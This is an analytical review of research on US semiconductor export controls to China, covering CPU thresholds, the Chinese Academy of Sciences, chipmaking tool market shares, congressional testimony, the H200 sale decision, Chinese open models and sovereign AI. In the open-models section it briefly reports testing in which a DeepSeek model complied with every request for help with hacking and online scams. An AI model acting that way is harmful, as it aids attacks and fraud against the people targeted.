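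By then, CSET had analysed more than 900 AI chip products. Four processors that the post classed as CPUs (Tesla's D1 and three from Tachyum's Prodigy line) appeared to need a regular licence for export to China under the 2023 thresholds. Another 13, all Intel Xeon server CPUs, appeared to fall into the lighter tier.

BIS probably hadn't meant to control CPUs. Its list of targeted chips left them out, although a separate anti-terrorism control it updated at the same time did mention them. But designers were adding circuits for matrix calculations to their CPUs, which pushed some over the limits. Running a model on a CPU avoids the delay of moving data to a separate AI chip, and the code is easier to write. The South Korean cloud provider Naver was already replacing Nvidia chips with Xeon CPUs for some AI applications.

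Exempting CPUs would give China more chips for running AI models. It could also help China develop new models, because companies could move everyday work to CPUs and free scarce AI chips for training.

Keeping the controls had drawbacks too. American designers would probably disable the matrix circuits and sell slower versions in China. Chinese buyers might still fear a wider cutoff and switch to domestic designers such as Loongson. That would take revenue from American companies and give their Chinese competitors more money for development. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, though that figure covers the whole company, not just the affected products.

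The post did not choose between the two, but it recommended changes if BIS kept CPUs under control. Foundries would need a different warning sign, because the existing one was the presence of high-bandwidth memory, which few CPUs have. BIS would also need to explain how to calculate a CPU's speed, since manufacturers often list both a normal and a faster "boost" clock speed. The post also recommended that BIS consider controlling the licensed designs on which most CPUs depend.

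According to a disclosure at the end of the post, Feldgoise and Dohmen also consulted for the law firm Covington & Burling on semiconductor policy. No clients are listed. The post's warnings about American revenue would suit chip companies, but it doesn't clearly recommend exempting CPUs, which would also suit them.

### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

Loongson grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation that answers directly to China's cabinet. *Fueling China's Innovation* (McFaul, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) examines how the academy produces research, helps start companies and advises the government. The academy has 115 research institutes and employs almost 62,000 researchers. In 2023 it accounted for 28% of China's spending on basic research.

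They used a collection of mostly English-language papers to compare the academy with foreign institutions, and a Chinese database to study its individual institutes. The academy published more papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than any other institution. It also led in highly cited papers (the top 10% for their field and year), and its annual output of these more than doubled between 2010 and 2022. The number of its researchers on an annual list of the most-cited scientists rose from 39 in 2014 to 211 in 2023, when only Harvard had more.

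The institutes published 23,431 AI-related papers in the Chinese database between 2010 and 2021, more than twice as many as Wuhan University, the next-largest producer. Eight of the institutes wrote half of these papers.

Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, as McFaul and colleagues acknowledge. They are still better than a count of papers, because Chinese researchers have strong incentives to publish often and some use paper mills, which print poor work for a fee. But the rankings don't adjust for an institution's size. The academy reported 56,000 research staff in 2019, compared with 7,579 at Harvard, so its world lead in highly cited papers doesn't show that it uses its people or money especially well.

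The academy supports companies through investment funds, licences, contract research and shared laboratories. In 1984 its Institute of Computing Technology gave 11 of its researchers seed money for what became the computer maker Lenovo. The institute also helped launch the supercomputer company Sugon. Dohmen (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, reported that Sugon and the academy's main investment company together provided seed funding in 2014 for Hygon, which designs CPUs. BIS put Sugon and Hygon on the Entity List in 2019.

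Dohmen told The Wire China in 2026 that the academy's relationship with a company continues after it invests, often through joint research and shared staff. Lenovo and Sugon show how the system works, but they are famous because they did well, so they don't show how often it succeeds. McFaul and colleagues say that measuring the academy's overall contribution would take more work. They also point out that its roles can conflict, because scientists who pursue commercial projects may have less time for basic research, and the academy may advise the government against reforms that would reduce its own influence.

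### Chipmaking equipment

In July 2025 Feldgoise and Dohmen examined chipmaking equipment, the area where China depended most on foreign suppliers, in an analysis for CSET. They compared market shares in 2019 and 2024 using the data behind the Supply Chain Explorer, an online guide to the chip industry from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. TechInsights collected the underlying revenue figures from the companies and filled gaps with public information and modelling.

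| Type of tool | China's gain, 2019–2024 (percentage points) | China's share in 2024 | Largest share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing (flattens the wafer) | 8 | Nearly 11% in 2023 | United States, 60% |
| Dry etch (engraves the pattern) | 9 | 11% | United States, 59% |
| Dry stripping (removes leftover coating) | 17 | 35% | China and Japan, 35% each |
| Deposition (adds thin layers) | 6 | 7% | United States, 61% |
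| Lithography (prints the pattern) | Almost none | 4% or less | Netherlands, 79% |
| Advanced packaging (fabrication tools for joining chips) | 4 | 7% | United States, 65% |
| Linear and discrete test (checks simpler chips) | 24 | 69% | China, 69% |

China did best with simpler tools. It made almost no progress in lithography, the most complex category, and held only 4% of the market even for one older type of lithography machine used to make less advanced chips. Despite the overall deposition figure, China had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, the most advanced kind, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time.

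China's gain in dry stripping tools was one of the most impressive, but its largest supplier, Mattson Technology, was an American-based company that a Chinese state-backed investor bought in 2016. The market was also worth only about $300 million in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etch. Naura, a Chinese company, is better evidence of domestic progress. Its share of the market for physical vapour deposition, one way of coating wafers with thin films, rose from 1% to 10% in five years.

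Feldgoise and Dohmen thought export controls had almost certainly increased demand for Chinese tools, but Chinese state investment was rising over the same period, and market shares can't separate the two effects. They also warned that market share lags behind innovation and reveals little about what a particular machine can do. The data omits tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself, which could be an important gap because Patel and colleagues describe Huawei as having set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier. The data also doesn't show where companies sold their machines, so Chinese toolmakers could have gained global share simply by selling more to Chinese factories.

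Chinese toolmakers kept growing after the study. Three were among the world's 20 largest equipment makers by sales in 2025, up from one in 2022, and Naura had climbed from eighth to fifth, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). But Silverado (2026), a Washington policy group, reported that China also imported a record amount of chipmaking equipment in 2025.

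## 2024 to 2026: whether the controls work, and the turn to open models

A month after their Huawei snapshot, Dohmen and Feldgoise wrote "The Limits of the China Chip Ban" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024) with Charles Kupchan. They argued that the chip controls would achieve less than Washington hoped, doing little to hold back China's military and helping to preserve the American lead in AI only for a while.

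Part of the military argument was that an army would need few chips. If China's armed forces and their commercial partners smuggled in 3,500 Nvidia H100s, about 0.25% of expected 2024 shipments, they could supposedly train a "relatively advanced large language model in only 11 minutes".

That can't be right for a full training run. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so in 11 minutes (660 seconds) 3,500 of them could perform no more than

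$$3{,}500 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 660 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. OpenAI needed more than a hundred times as many, about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$, to train GPT-3 in 2020. The 11 minutes probably comes from an industry speed test in which a cluster of about this size completed a short stretch of training on a model as large as GPT-3. At 40% of peak speed, the whole job would take between two and three days. The argument mostly survives the correction, since a few days is still fast for a small smuggled batch, but GPT-3 was already an old model by 2024.

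The three authors expected a chip shortage to slow the spread of AI through China's economy once stockpiles ran out. But the controls also forced Chinese factories to buy Chinese tools, which gave toolmakers the revenue to develop better ones. SMIC was then five or six years behind the best foreign factories and still relied on foreign machines. Once China could make those machines itself, the controls would lose most of their effect. American and allied companies would also lose sales in China, though the AI boom meant that Nvidia could easily sell its chips elsewhere for the time being.

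They therefore wanted the US government to use the delay to develop the next kind of computing, such as chips that calculate with light or imitate the brain. They welcomed the $52 billion for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but thought the act favoured incremental improvements. Their plan depended on a breakthrough arriving before China caught up, and they couldn't say when either would happen.

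### The February 2025 testimony

Dohmen gave the fullest account of her own views to the USCC on 6 February 2025. She started from the premise that export controls alone can delay China's technological progress but cannot prevent it. She thought people too often treated whether the controls worked as a yes-or-no question, when the answer depended on the objective.

She saw little effect on military modernisation. Most weapons use older, well-tested chips that the controls don't cover. Many military AI systems, including the computer vision used for surveillance and detecting threats, also need less computing power than large language models. The army could meet most of its remaining needs with Chinese chips, smuggled chips and weaker chips that it could import legally. The controls might make this more expensive, but Beijing had shown it would pay.

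This argument is convincing for the weapons of 2025 but less so for the future uses she mentioned, such as helping commanders make decisions. An army that ran large models throughout its forces would need a large, steady supply of chips, and smuggling would be a poorer substitute for buying them legally.

Dohmen thought it was too soon to judge the controls' effect on AI development more broadly. Some of China's most advanced models still relied on American chips that companies had stockpiled, smuggled or bought legally because the chips fell below the control thresholds. She expected the stockpiles to last "the next few years", after which the controls would have a stronger effect. The *Foreign Affairs* essay had said only seven months earlier that the stockpiles would run out soon. Her forecast depended on more computing power continuing to produce better models.

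She thought the controls on chipmaking equipment were probably working better than those on chips, partly because the Netherlands and Japan had imposed their own. Without foreign machines, China would struggle to replace the chips it could no longer buy. But Chinese factories had stockpiled machines too, so these controls would also take time to have their full effect.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just shown another way around the shortage by training an advanced reasoning model on limited hardware. It did this by improving its training methods and the way its chips exchanged data. Dohmen said that more engineering of this kind could undermine the chip controls. However, American companies with many more chips can also use DeepSeek's methods, so the methods do not necessarily close the gap.

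Dohmen considered the controls fairly effective but was wary of them because of how they changed incentives in China. In her account, Beijing had promoted a domestic chip industry for years, but Chinese companies kept choosing better foreign products. Factories preferred foreign tools, designers preferred plants in Taiwan and South Korea, and customers preferred Nvidia's chips. The controls took away many of those choices, which helped Chinese suppliers most in equipment, where Dohmen also thought the controls were holding China back the most.

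#### Allies and recommendations

Dohmen did not think Washington could keep persuading allies one rule at a time. Governments usually justify export controls by pointing to a weapon, but the link between a chipmaking machine and a future danger from AI is much less direct. She cited Kevin Wolf's earlier testimony that Washington had not convinced some allies of that link. She wanted the United States to explain what the controls were for and provide evidence that they served common interests.

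She made three recommendations:

1. The government should get better evidence about China's technological progress. She supported a new research centre that would analyse openly available sources.
2. Congress should require the Commerce Department to plan for different scenarios before it issues new controls. Officials would have to state their objectives and assumptions, estimate the cost to American and allied companies, and consider how China might respond. BIS would check the results afterwards, with more money for analysis and enforcement.
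3. The United States should invest more in its own technology, through basic research, training and manufacturing. Dohmen considered this the top priority because Washington has only a limited ability to obstruct China.

The second recommendation would require officials to write down in advance what success meant, which would make disputes over the controls easier to settle. The third was on the same subject as *Spurring Science*, her 2023 data brief on federal AI grants. At the hearing she added that immigration policy should bring in more skilled workers, and that public money should fund areas where private investors were reluctant to invest. She gave the example of semiconductors, which take a lot of capital and pay back slowly, and said venture capitalists had largely moved on to software.

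#### The commissioners' questions

Commissioner Leland Miller pressed Dohmen on the claim that controls speed up China's chip industry, according to the transcript in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025). He quoted the *Foreign Affairs* essay and said the point would have been interesting in 2015, but he could not now imagine China abandoning its pursuit of self-sufficiency even if the United States dropped its controls. Another witness, Tim Khang of the intelligence company Strider Technologies, agreed that China would innovate anyway.

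Dohmen accepted that China's drive for self-sufficiency was decades old, but said Chinese companies now needed it to succeed. Toolmakers have to test and improve their machines inside working factories, and Chinese chipmakers had little reason to help them while they could buy foreign equipment. Now some had set up pilot lines specifically for domestic tools.

Her answer explains how the controls could have accelerated China's progress, but it doesn't address Miller's point that lifting them might not slow it down again. Factories that have spent years adapting to Chinese tools may keep using them, and Beijing can compel those that don't want to. In late 2025, it required chipmakers to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The order supports Miller's view of Beijing's determination, but it also suggests that many factories still preferred foreign machines when they could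 get them.

Miller asked each witness to rate export controls on a scale from "absolutely critical" to "counterproductive". Dohmen rated them "somewhere between useful and important". She later told the commission's chair, Reva Price, that the United States was still ahead in semiconductors but was buying time.

Michael Kuiken, the hearing's co-chair, asked about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The commission had recommended a national effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. Dohmen replied that the country that spread a technology through its economy most effectively might gain more than the one that invented it. She also encouraged the United States to consider alternatives to large language models, as China was doing, for example through research on brain-computer interfaces.

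### Tighter controls or more sales

Many critics of the controls think they do more harm than good. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that controls are worthwhile only if they slow China significantly and give the United States time to strengthen its lead. Dohmen's test is similar, but the article concludes that the policy was failing on both counts. RealClearMarkets' *China Has Withstood the Export Restrictions That Hold the US Back* (2026) calls the 2022 controls futile, citing a 5-nanometre chip from SMIC.

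A single advanced chip is weak evidence that China can make AI chips in the numbers it wants. In a chapter of the Oxford Semiconductor Conference's *OSC 2025 Compendium* (2026), Dohmen and Sam Bresnick describe SMIC's 5-nanometre production as limited, with low yields and high costs, while the best foreign factories had reached 2 nanometres. SMIC may be able to supply some phones at that cost without being able to make enough AI chips.

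On the other side, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues that democracies could gain a commanding lead by 2028 if governments tighten the controls on computing power. It also wants governments to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training a new model on an existing one's outputs. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

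CNAS (2026) provides some support for this view. It reported in August that Chinese developers were building their models with smuggled American-designed chips, foreign data centres and distillation. Companies would probably not resort to these methods if Chinese chips were good enough. The same findings also show that much still gets past the controls.

#### The H200 decision and China's chip supply

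In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, subject to the 25% fee. The H200 has the same peak computing speed as the H100, which gives it a TPP of

$$989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800,$$

more than three times the threshold of 4,800.

China already had a chip this fast on paper. Dohmen and Bresnick calculated a TPP of 15,400 to 16,400 for the Bili 100 series from the Chinese designer Biren, or about 40% of the figure for Nvidia's newer B200. China's larger problem was making enough chips. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's total computing output for 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

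The reasoning in the *Foreign Affairs* essay suggests that selling H200s would take some revenue from Chinese chip designers. It also relieves the shortage that the controls were supposed to create. The second effect is probably larger, because memory supply and factory yields were limiting Huawei's output more than weak demand was. If Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes, competition from Nvidia won't reduce its revenue much yet.

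The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Dohmen's forecast that the controls would have a real effect within a few years. In a separate paper on national AI strategies, CSET put the American share of the world's AI computing power at 75% and China's at 15%. Much of China's share probably still comes from foreign chips, because China makes so few AI chips itself. Chinese companies were also hurrying to rent capacity abroad, and Tencent expected delays to its models after the November 2026 rule. The shortage is real, but the H200 decision, smuggling and foreign data centres make it hard to tell how severe it would have been under the controls Dohmen was assessing.

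The effect on Chinese models is less clear. According to the same CSET paper, China had nine of the ten best open models. Kyle Chan, who also testified at the 2025 hearing, told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power and the race to AGI were all that mattered. By then, Dohmen's work had turned to open models, a part of the competition where computing power mattered less.

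### Open models

Dohmen's earlier work was mostly about what China could buy or make, but from mid-2025 she wrote more about which countries' AI the rest of the world would use. She had already raised the importance of adoption at the hearing, and DeepSeek's success gave her a reason to pursue it. In their 2026 chapter, she and Bresnick still argue that the hardware controls hinder China while probably speeding up its chip industry.

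Her article with Owen Daniels appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 25 July 2025. CSET's *China's Overlooked AI Strategy* (2025) summarises it as examining how models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 were challenging American dominance. Daniels and Dohmen saw these releases as a source of soft power. They wrote that Chinese open models "could win international goodwill and position China as an AI benefactor", a passage PYMNTS quoted in *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*.

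Open models appeal to users partly because of their price and partly because users can change them. Anyone who downloads one can adapt it to a local language or a particular business, and the original developer can't later switch it off. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the USCC, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which wide use helps Chinese developers improve their models, which then attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

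That month RAND published a longer paper on the subject, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026), which compared the American and Chinese governments' AI action plans. Both plans supported open models. This was a change for the United States, whose leading developers had mostly kept their models closed. Daniels and Dohmen recommended more support for American open models and incentives for companies to release them under permissive licences. They also called for a "recalibration" of export controls.

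These proposals give Washington a goal that restrictions alone can't achieve, because it could limit China's chip supply and still lose users abroad if the cheapest adequate model came from China. But a model's popularity, as measured by the number of variants on Hugging Face, doesn't automatically give China political influence. A company in Nigeria or Brazil may use Qwen because it is free, without thinking any better of Beijing.

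Open models can also damage their country's reputation. The US Commerce Department found serious security weaknesses in Chinese open models, according to CNAS. One DeepSeek model complied with every request testers made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

Dohmen's press comments focused more on hardware. In 2025 she and Feldgoise spoke to Bloomberg about China's difficulty in building lithography machines. That November she contributed to a CNBC article on Huawei's chip clusters and China's cheap energy, according to CSET's *China's key weapons in its AI battle with the U.S.* (2025). She also commented on the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies, which was encouraging innovation but reducing profits.

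#### Sovereign AI

Dohmen's 2026 chapter with Bresnick, "The Geopolitics of the AI Buildout", combined her work on chips and open models. They examined sovereign AI, the idea that a country should develop and control its own AI, and how much independence a government can get in computing hardware, data and models. They concluded that most countries can't control all three and are settling for what they call "hybrid sovereignty".

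Countries have the least choice in hardware. A country can build a data centre on its own land, but it usually has to fill it with American-designed chips made in Taiwan. The United Arab Emirates is planning a one-gigawatt computing cluster with OpenAI, Oracle and other foreign companies. The country needed permission from the US Commerce Department for the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. The project is meant to make the Emirates more independent, but it depends on continued American approval.

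Governments have much more control over data. Many already require companies to store sensitive information inside the country. They can also collect material in local languages, which developers of the leading American models have tended to neglect. Singapore's SEA-LION models, for example, cover 11 Southeast Asian languages. Dohmen and Bresnick acknowledge that this advantage may shrink as the largest developers train on more languages.

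Most countries can afford to adapt an open model but not to train one from scratch. Taiwan built its TAIDE model on open models from Meta and Google, partly to counter the anti-Taiwan bias in Chinese ones. The Nigerian company EqualyzAI adopted Chinese open models because they were cheaper and more flexible than American closed ones. Dohmen and Bresnick warn that such models often have weak safeguards, which leaves each user responsible for making them safe. It is also unclear how their developers will make enough money to keep releasing them.

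The phrase "hybrid sovereignty" is broad enough to cover almost any country that uses foreign chips and local data. In practice, it means that governments should avoid depending on any single foreign country when they have a choice. CNAS (2026) found that only a few places, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, had working programmes in all three areas. Many others had isolated projects in one or two.

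The risk of losing access became real on 12 June 2026, when BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone until 1 July. According to Lawfare, the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. On 13 June, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised it as available across borders. BIS had put Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, on the Entity List in January 2025.

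However, China may stop releasing its best models openly. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) cited July reports that China was considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. Countries could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded but might have to look elsewhere for newer ones.
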